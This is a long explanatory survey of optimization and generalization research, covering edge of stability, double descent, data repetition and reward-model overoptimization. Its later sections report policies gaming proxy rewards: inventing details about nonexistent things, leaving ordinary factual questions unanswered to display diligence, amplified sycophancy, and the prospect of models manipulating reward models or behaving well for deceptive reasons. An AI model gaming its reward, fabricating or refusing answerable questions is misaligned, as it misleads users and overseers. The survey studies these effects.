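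The penalty came from theory. Earlier work had calculated that training with small batches and a learning rate η approximately minimizes

L + (η/4) × average of ‖∇L_B‖²

where ∇L_B is the gradient on one batch. Small-batch training thus favors weights at which every batch has a small gradient. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly and recovered the last part of the missing accuracy. Adding it to ordinary training made little difference, as one would expect if that training already had the same preference.

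However, longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 points before the penalty was added. Most of the original gap therefore arose because the network was not optimized well with so few updates, as Hoffer and colleagues had argued. SAM did not help significantly in this setting.

Randomly cropping and flipping images still introduced some randomness, so the team removed it by preparing ten fixed versions of every image in advance. Full-batch training reached 95.11 percent on this larger dataset, compared with 95.20 percent for ordinary training.

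These experiments are good evidence that noise isn't necessary for generalization, at least in image classifiers on CIFAR-10, but they did not produce a better way to train. The full-batch recipe needed ten times as many passes through the data, plus extra gradients for the penalty, and the team did not recommend it for practical use.

### The edge of stability

Batch noise is not the only thing that limits sharpness, because the learning rate does too. Suppose the loss is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

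new x = (1 − ηS) × old x

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and S = 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps across the minimum but gets closer to it. With S = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and the jumps grow without limit. The jumps grow whenever S is above 2/η, which is 200 in this example.

Classical theory recommends a learning rate η small enough to keep the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the full dataset at every update and found that the sharpness instead rose to 2/η and hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they reduced the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher threshold.

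Keeping the sharpness below 2/η throughout training, where η is the learning rate, required impractically low rates. When one network was trained at an extremely small rate, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228, so staying below 2/η would require a rate under 0.0009.

The finding only partly applies to ordinary training with small batches, where the sharpness doesn't settle at a particular value, though higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues didn't claim that low sharpness improves generalization.

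### Central flows

The 2021 paper did not explain why the weights didn't diverge once the sharpness passed 2/η. Damian and others found the reason in 2023 by including a term that the standard analysis leaves out. Cohen, Damian and colleagues then used this explanation to predict the path of training in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024).

Suppose the weights bounce back and forth across a valley along the direction u, at a distance x from the middle. The gradient there is approximately

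∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient in the middle of the valley. The second pushes the weights back across the valley, but it averages to zero because x keeps changing sign. The third depends on x², so it doesn't cancel, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger bounces therefore reduce the sharpness faster, until it falls below 2/η and the bounces shrink.

Averaging over the bounces gives a smooth path that the team calls a central flow:

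dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average of x². The team calculated it, rather than fitting it to the data, as the one value at which the push towards lower sharpness exactly cancels the network's tendency to become sharper. This value matched the measured size of the bounces in a small image transformer, and the predicted weights stayed close to the real ones over thousands of updates. The derivation is informal, but its numerical predictions are demanding. A similar analysis of RMSProp, a relative of Adam, indicates that it moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

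The edge of stability has had some influence on experiments. Geiping and colleagues attributed the sudden spikes in their full-batch loss to it and responded with a slow warmup and strong gradient clipping. Both remedies were already common, so the theory helped them diagnose the problem more than solve it. The 2024 paper on central flows expresses the hope that its theory will help people design new optimizers. That theory covers only full-batch training, which developers almost never use, and does not explain why networks tend to become sharper.

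## Double descent, model size and repeated data

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed that test error falls twice as a model grows, a pattern they named double descent. The error first falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly. Beyond that size it falls again, often below its earlier minimum. The textbook curve, in their account, shows only the first fall and the rise, which implies that a network able to memorize random labels is far too large for its data and should do badly on new examples.

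Their clearest example was a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusted only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, it fitted the training data exactly but was useless on new digits. With many more features, it beat the best of the smaller networks. When many sets of weights fitted the data, they chose the one with the smallest norm, which is also the one gradient descent would reach if it started from zero. Extra features make fits with smaller norms possible, and these tend to be smoother. In a toy problem with ten data points, the norm fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

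Belkin and colleagues suggested that researchers had overlooked the peak because it is narrow and because regularization and early stopping hide it. But *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper about three decades earlier.

### Larger models, longer training and more data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in modern networks. In one experiment they gave 15 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained ResNet18 classifiers of many widths for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked around the width at which the networks became able to memorize the training labels. The standard ResNet18, the widest they trained, was well past the peak.

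"Deep Double Descent" defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error, and proposed that test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the dataset. Longer training raises the number, so a large network's test error can fall, rise to the peak and fall again during a single run.

More data moves the peak towards larger models, because a model has to be larger to fit more examples. This can make extra data harmful. On a German-to-English translation task, some sizes of Transformer did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. More data still helped models that were much smaller or much larger.

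Wrong labels make the peak much bigger. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNets' error only leveled off near the threshold, although there was a real peak on CIFAR-100 and in translation. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, describes the peak without added label noise as small and easy to miss. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no double descent during training on CIFAR-10 when fewer than about 2.5 percent of the labels were wrong. Stopping each run at its best point removed most of the peaks, and Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data worsen performance when they did this.

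### Why the error peaks

A straight line has two parameters, so it can fit two measurements exactly. If the measurements are 0.01 apart horizontally and one of them is 0.1 too high, the line's slope is wrong by 10. Many more measurements would average out the error, but adding many more parameters can also help, because a fit with a small norm spreads the error over many small weights.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated this effect for linear regression with p parameters and n examples. In the simplest case, the features are unrelated and equally variable. Let γ = p/n, let σ² be the variance of the noise in the answers, and let r² be the squared length of the true weights. For large p and n, the test error, leaving out the unavoidable σ², is

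σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

Below the threshold, all of this error comes from fitting noise, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Above the threshold, the noise term shrinks as the model grows. The other term appears because n examples can determine the weights along only n of the p directions, so the fit misses part of the true weights.

For a model with 1,000 parameters, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formula gives the third column of this table:

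| γ | Examples | Test error, no penalty | Test error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.25 | 4.19 |

Near the threshold, the fitted model's error is about twice the error of 5 that comes from always predicting zero. The error more than doubles when the training set grows from 200 examples to 909. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect.

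The formula explains the peak but not the success of very large models. In this simple case, error is always lowest somewhere below the threshold. Hastie and colleagues found that the largest models did best only under other assumptions. In one example, the features are noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities, so each new feature adds information about them. Their models also use fixed features, whereas deep networks learn them.

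### Removing the peak with a penalty

The last column of the table comes from adding a penalty, λ times the squared norm of the weights, to the sum of squared errors. This penalty is closely related to weight decay. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that the best λ in this setting is pσ²/r², which is 200 in the example whatever the size of the dataset. With this λ, more data never raises the expected test error. They proved a similar result for larger models.

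The penalty works because it limits how strongly the fit can respond to noise in directions where the data barely vary. It also worked in convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, where test error mostly fell as the networks grew when weight decay was tuned separately for each size. No single value was best for all sizes. The guarantee does not cover every kind of data. The team constructed a two-feature problem in which adding a second training example raises the error from about 8.16 to 8.18 even with the best penalty.

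In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) questioned whether the horizontal axis of these graphs measures a single quantity. Belkin's experiment with decision trees increased the parameter count first by adding leaves to one tree and then, once that tree was full, by averaging more trees. The second descent began exactly at the switch. Curth et al. could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

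The switch is less obvious in linear regression. Once there are more features than the n training examples, the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to compressing the features into n combinations and fitting one weight to each. Adding more features improves the combinations without adding fitted weights. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against an estimate of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs, the curves returned to the traditional U shape.

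This is a strong objection to the idea that double descent overturned classical statistics. It matters less to someone choosing a model size, because the error still peaks when they add parameters in the usual way. The paper also excludes deep networks from its scope.

### Large models came first

Practitioners were using large networks before the work on double descent, which made the practice seem less strange but did not persuade them to adopt it. Belkin and colleagues noted that choosing a network large enough to fit its training data easily was already a best practice, and Nakkiran and colleagues described "larger models are better" as conventional wisdom among practitioners.

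Jeffares and van der Schaar write that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, though they credit it with inspiring some new methods. It's probably absent because pretraining mostly uses fresh text. If a model trains on each passage only once, its training loss stays close to its loss on held-out text and never approaches zero, so the model stays far from the interpolation threshold. Chinchilla led developers to use more data per parameter, which moved their models even further from that threshold.

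The forum post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* also uses double descent in an argument about safety, taking it as evidence that training strongly favors simple solutions. The post suggests that this preference could produce networks that pursue simple stand-ins for the intended goal, or that behave well in training for deceptive reasons. These suggestions go well beyond the evidence, because there is little to learn about a network's goals from a preference for small weights in regression. It is hard to find a safety decision based on this argument.

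### Repeating a small part of the data

Research on repeated text is a better place to look for theory's influence on practice, because models can memorize passages they see many times. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied this at Anthropic in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 90 percent of the tokens were fresh and the other 10 percent came from a small sample repeated many times.

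Repeating about 100 million tokens 100 times did the most damage to a model with 800 million parameters, raising its test loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger sample fewer times, or a smaller sample more times, did less damage.

The team explained this with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and perfectly memorized text has a loss of 0. Suppose that memorizing the repeated text uses so much of the larger model's capacity that it does as badly as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

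0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favors memorization even though the model gets worse at predicting new text. A billion tokens seen ten times would be too much to memorize, and 10 million tokens seen 1,000 times would take up little of the model's capacity. The damage should therefore be greatest between these extremes.

Two observations support the connection to double descent. The damage from repetition peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, and when 90 percent of the data was repeated, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. The team hypothesized that memorization took up model capacity, but did not measure how much. Repetition also hurt some abilities more than others. With only 3 percent repeated text, some models copied a repeated paragraph only as well as models a third of their size, though their overall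 loss was only slightly worse.

Hernandez and colleagues recommended watching for training loss near zero on repeated text, which follows from their explanation. They also warned developers of large models about overfitting prized sources such as Wikipedia and books. This warning was relevant to existing practice, since OpenAI had gone through its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times when training GPT-3. There seems to be no public record of a developer changing its data mixture because of this work, though Anthropic may have done so privately.

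Developers were already removing duplicates simply because experiments had shown that it helped, and those results did not depend on double descent. In 2021, DeepMind's Gopher team compared models with 1.4 billion parameters and found that deduplication improved them. Another group measured harm from duplicated documents the same year.

### How many passes are harmless

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied a different case, in which a developer has too little text and repeats all of it equally. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens without repetition.

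They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The fitted constant R* was about 15. The formula then gives these values:

| Passes through the data | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U |
| 4 | 3.7 U |
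| 16 | 10.5 U |
| 44 | 15.1 U |
| No limit | 16 U |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much text, but further passes help little after about 16. Under the law, extra computation should go to more passes before more parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, using 27 percent fewer parameters than under the Chinchilla rule gave a lower loss for the same computation.

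These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because going through a whole dataset four times is very different from seeing a thousandth of it 100 times. But the practical rule of about four passes came from measured losses, not from double descent. Meta had already trained its Galactica models for 4.25 passes in 2022 and seen held-out loss fall throughout. The formula can't represent overfitting, because D′ never decreases. In some runs with 44 passes, test loss rose partway through training, and the final loss was much higher than the formula predicted. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularization could prevent this.

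In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues looked for such regularization for developers with plenty of chips but little text. With ordinary settings, adding passes and parameters eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value, and once they tuned it, performance kept improving as models grew. The theorem about penalties in linear regression gave reason to hope for this, but it could not have supplied the factor of 30, because its formula requires the noise level and the size of the true weights, and nobody knows what these would be for text. A search over weight-decay values finds the best one without the theorem.

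*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) uses linear regression to argue that the useful number of passes grows with the size of the dataset. If so, the figure of 15 does not hold for every dataset.

More recent work on limited data still relies mainly on fitted laws. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) starts from the Chinchilla formula, fitted to single-pass runs, and measures how far the loss rises above it when data is repeated. The gap grows faster than the number of repetitions and is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The paper therefore adds an overfitting penalty that grows faster than the ratio of model size to unique data. For a fixed, repeated dataset, this law implies that loss eventually rises as the model grows and does not fall again. A developer following this law would respond to overfitting by choosing a smaller model, whereas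 the double descent curve might suggest trying a larger one.

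## How gold reward falls when a reward model is optimized too hard

A language model can also overfit to a reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want because it learns from a limited number of human comparisons. Training for a higher proxy score usually improves the answers at first, but if it continues long enough, the answers may get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

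Developers had often seen overoptimization but rarely measured it carefully, because people would have had to judge answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human judges with a second reward model.

### A reward model in place of people

The OpenAI team took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The team kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model, called the policy, against each proxy and tracked its proxy and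 gold scores. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters, and the team shifted the scores so that its average before optimization was zero.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling to optimize against the proxy reward model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

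One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

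Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. The example also shows a limit of the experiment, since the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but doesn't detect differences between the gold model and people's judgments.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. An answer's probability under the optimized policy is divided by its probability under the starting policy, and the KL divergence, in nats, is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over answers from the optimized policy.

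For best-of-n, it follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes an answer at position u that many times more likely. Averaging log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to the true value when the same answer rarely comes up twice.

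With d = √KL, the gold reward R followed a different law for each method:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Each method has its own fitted values of the constants α and β. With a larger α, gold reward rises faster at first, and with a larger β, it starts to fall earlier.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βe^(α/β − 1).

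Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The law then gives:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of 20 nats. It then falls more gently than for best-of-n. When each method reaches four times its peak's KL divergence, the whole gain is gone under the best-of-n law, but 61 percent of it remains under the reinforcement learning law.

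The team chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker, because the team chose its form after seeing the whole curves and then checked whether a fit to the early part predicted the rest. That law also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. No formula the team tried described the proxy scores satisfactorily.

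### What moves the peak

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay fixed while only β fell as the reward model grew. Because β sits in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location, a small change in β can move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.07.

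More comparisons also helped, though the constants didn't follow as simple a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. These were the only two sizes compared. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses language models as judges, associates higher gold ratings with both larger policies and larger judges. It fits six coefficients to 16 configurations, so the separate effects of policy size and judge size are uncertain.

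KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence for the same gain. The two methods looked similar on a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A larger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the curve, and stopping an unpenalized run at that point would have given the same gold reward. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between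 them. The team warned that these results might depend heavily on the training settings.

The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it leveled off in a recent experiment with a penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained open models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. The proxy score rose throughout, and by the end between 41 and 66 percent of its gain was not matched in the gold score. In single runs with tighter penalties, the gold score fell by at most 0.007 standard deviations from its peak, compared with 0.067 in a run with a looser one. This fits the early-stopping account, since a penalty that holds the policy near the top of the curve would produce a plateau, but a few single runs are weak evidence.

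### Why the gold score falls

The simplest explanation is that a high proxy score is partly luck. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a given proxy score,

average gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1, and answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. Researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart. It explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls, because in this formula a higher proxy score always means a higher average gold score.

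Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that more length is always better. The policy then writes ever longer answers, even after length stops helping. In this explanation, β reflects extremal failures and falls with larger reward models because they are more robust. This is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the cause, and the fitted value of β can't identify it.

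"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also discusses causal Goodhart, in which a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the paper's scaling laws might not hold for more capable ones.

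Wang and colleagues show more clearly how a reward model goes wrong. They asked policies about 300 studies, towns, companies and other things that don't exist. Their Qwen-based proxy scored confident detail higher than admissions of uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 83 to 95 percent before that training. Their Llama-based proxy rewarded displays of diligence. Policies trained against it invented details much less often, but left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

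According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), optimizing against a reward model makes a flaw more common if the flaw is overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Suppose a flaw appears in 10 percent of all answers but in 30 percent of the top-scoring hundredth. Best-of-100 sampling chooses mostly from near the top, so it will make the flaw roughly three times as common. The effect may not grow steadily as optimization increases, because rare answers with extreme scores can come to dominate the selection.

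### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy score with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the chance that the reward model's error exceeds t is 1/t³. If a policy gives answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If it gives answers with errors above 100,000 in one case out of 10,000, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence is about 0.002 nats. The gold score barely changes in either case, and a KL penalty does little to prevent either change. If the errors were normally distributed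 with standard deviation 1, the 1% policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. As the penalty loosens, the gold score grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly showed that the tail of the error determines whether overoptimizing a measure is useless or harmful.

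But heavy tails probably don't explain OpenAI's curves. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens with extreme scores, but using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. They couldn't search every string, and OpenAI's reward models may differ from the open ones.

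They therefore suspect that errors depend on quality, and that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. Selecting for high proxy scores can push the gold score below its starting level only if there is some such dependence. If errors were independent of quality, a better answer would be at least as likely as a worse one to pass any proxy-score threshold, so the selected answers couldn't be worse on average than the unselected ones.

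The theory of dependent errors is unsettled. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only in middling answers. The highest proxy scores then go to middling answers with large errors, so the gold score stays limited even though neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) concludes, in its own formal setting, that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when quality and error are both light-tailed. Neither result shows what the errors of a large commercial reward model look like.

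### The same curve without a reward model

Some methods train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven settings of the KL constraint. In place of the gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

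Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL constraint was loose, models were often at their best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant. Policy size had only a weak effect in OpenAI's experiments, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

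Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism behind it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective, which does not determine how much probability goes to answers outside the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain only two comparisons, one in which A was preferred to B and one in which B was preferred to A. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If all three answers started out equally likely, this is true when A and B each have half the probability, but also when they each have 5 percent and C has 90, even though nobody has judged C. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability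 onto answers outside the data.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

None of these accounts tells a developer how far to optimize with a given amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent gold reward, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the prompt or the rewards, and allows a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

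σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The KL budget comes first. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed. A standard inequality limits how far the average can move when the distribution changes by K nats:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0

Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes the right side as small as possible and gives σ√(2K).

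The amount of data sets the other bound. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. The developer therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM normal draws, which gives an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

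Aouad and colleagues also constructed a method whose gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound for large K and M, even with noisy preferences. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses to find their ranking, then picks the best suitable response that the KL budget allows.

If p = 0.01, the bound gives these values:

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL budget (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
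|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3σ |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1σ |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |

The advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The theory gives this rate of growth but not the right budget for a particular dataset, because nobody knows p for real prompts.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted gain with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M.

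Across all model sizes, noise levels and methods of optimization, the predicted form explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent of the variance. But a straight line in log M fit almost as well with the smallest proxy (99.0 percent) and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two forms are hard to tell apart because √(log M) only grows from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range of M tested. The experiment gives strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, and weaker evidence that they follow the square root.

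The bound also explains part of Gao's laws. Since √K is d, the gold reward can rise at most in proportion to d when gold scores are roughly normal. The bound doesn't explain the β term, because it is a ceiling that becomes flat once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), and the gold reward could either level off or fall beneath it. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward and optimizing harder never does harm. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but that warning holds only if real reward models are worse than the ideal one.

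The model also describes real reward models only loosely, because they generalize to answers that nobody has compared. Every test answer in the experiment was newly generated, so p has to stand in for this generalization. Gold scores for the four prompts that the team examined were skewed rather than normal. The fits cover the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice about the KL budget still needs a direct test.

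## What developers changed to limit reward-model overoptimization

Developers were already using the KL penalty and early stopping when Gao and colleagues published their overoptimization laws in October 2022, so neither can have come from the laws. Later changes could have, but most of the developers who explained their changes cited problems they had seen in their own training runs.

### Penalties and early stopping

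Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trace the standard recipe to two OpenAI projects, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. It trains the policy on

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy's probability of giving that answer, and π_ref is the starting model's. With β = 0.05, an answer that training has made 1,000 times more likely loses about 0.35 points.

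One reason Ziegler's team gave for the penalty was that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. This is an informal version of the extremal Goodhart explanation that Gao and colleagues gave three years later. After Ziegler's work, Stiennon's team measured the problem with human judges, and their results were reason enough to stop optimizing early. As their summarization model moved away from its starting point, people at first preferred its summaries more and then less, while the reward model predicted steady improvement.

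Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did no more than early stopping, but knowing when to stop requires human judgments, and a penalty is easier to apply. Çağatan and Akgün trained summarization models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which doesn't compare the model with its starting version. At a learning rate where KL-penalized training worked well, all the models quickly overoptimized. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at much lower rates and never beat the model it started from. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes may be noise.

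Direct preference optimization has the same constraint built in. Developers set the constraint's strength in advance through the parameter β, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Fresh comparisons between rounds

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the further the policy moves from the reward model's training data, the more the reward model has to extrapolate. Developers can fix this by asking people to compare the new policy's answers and retraining the reward model on the results.

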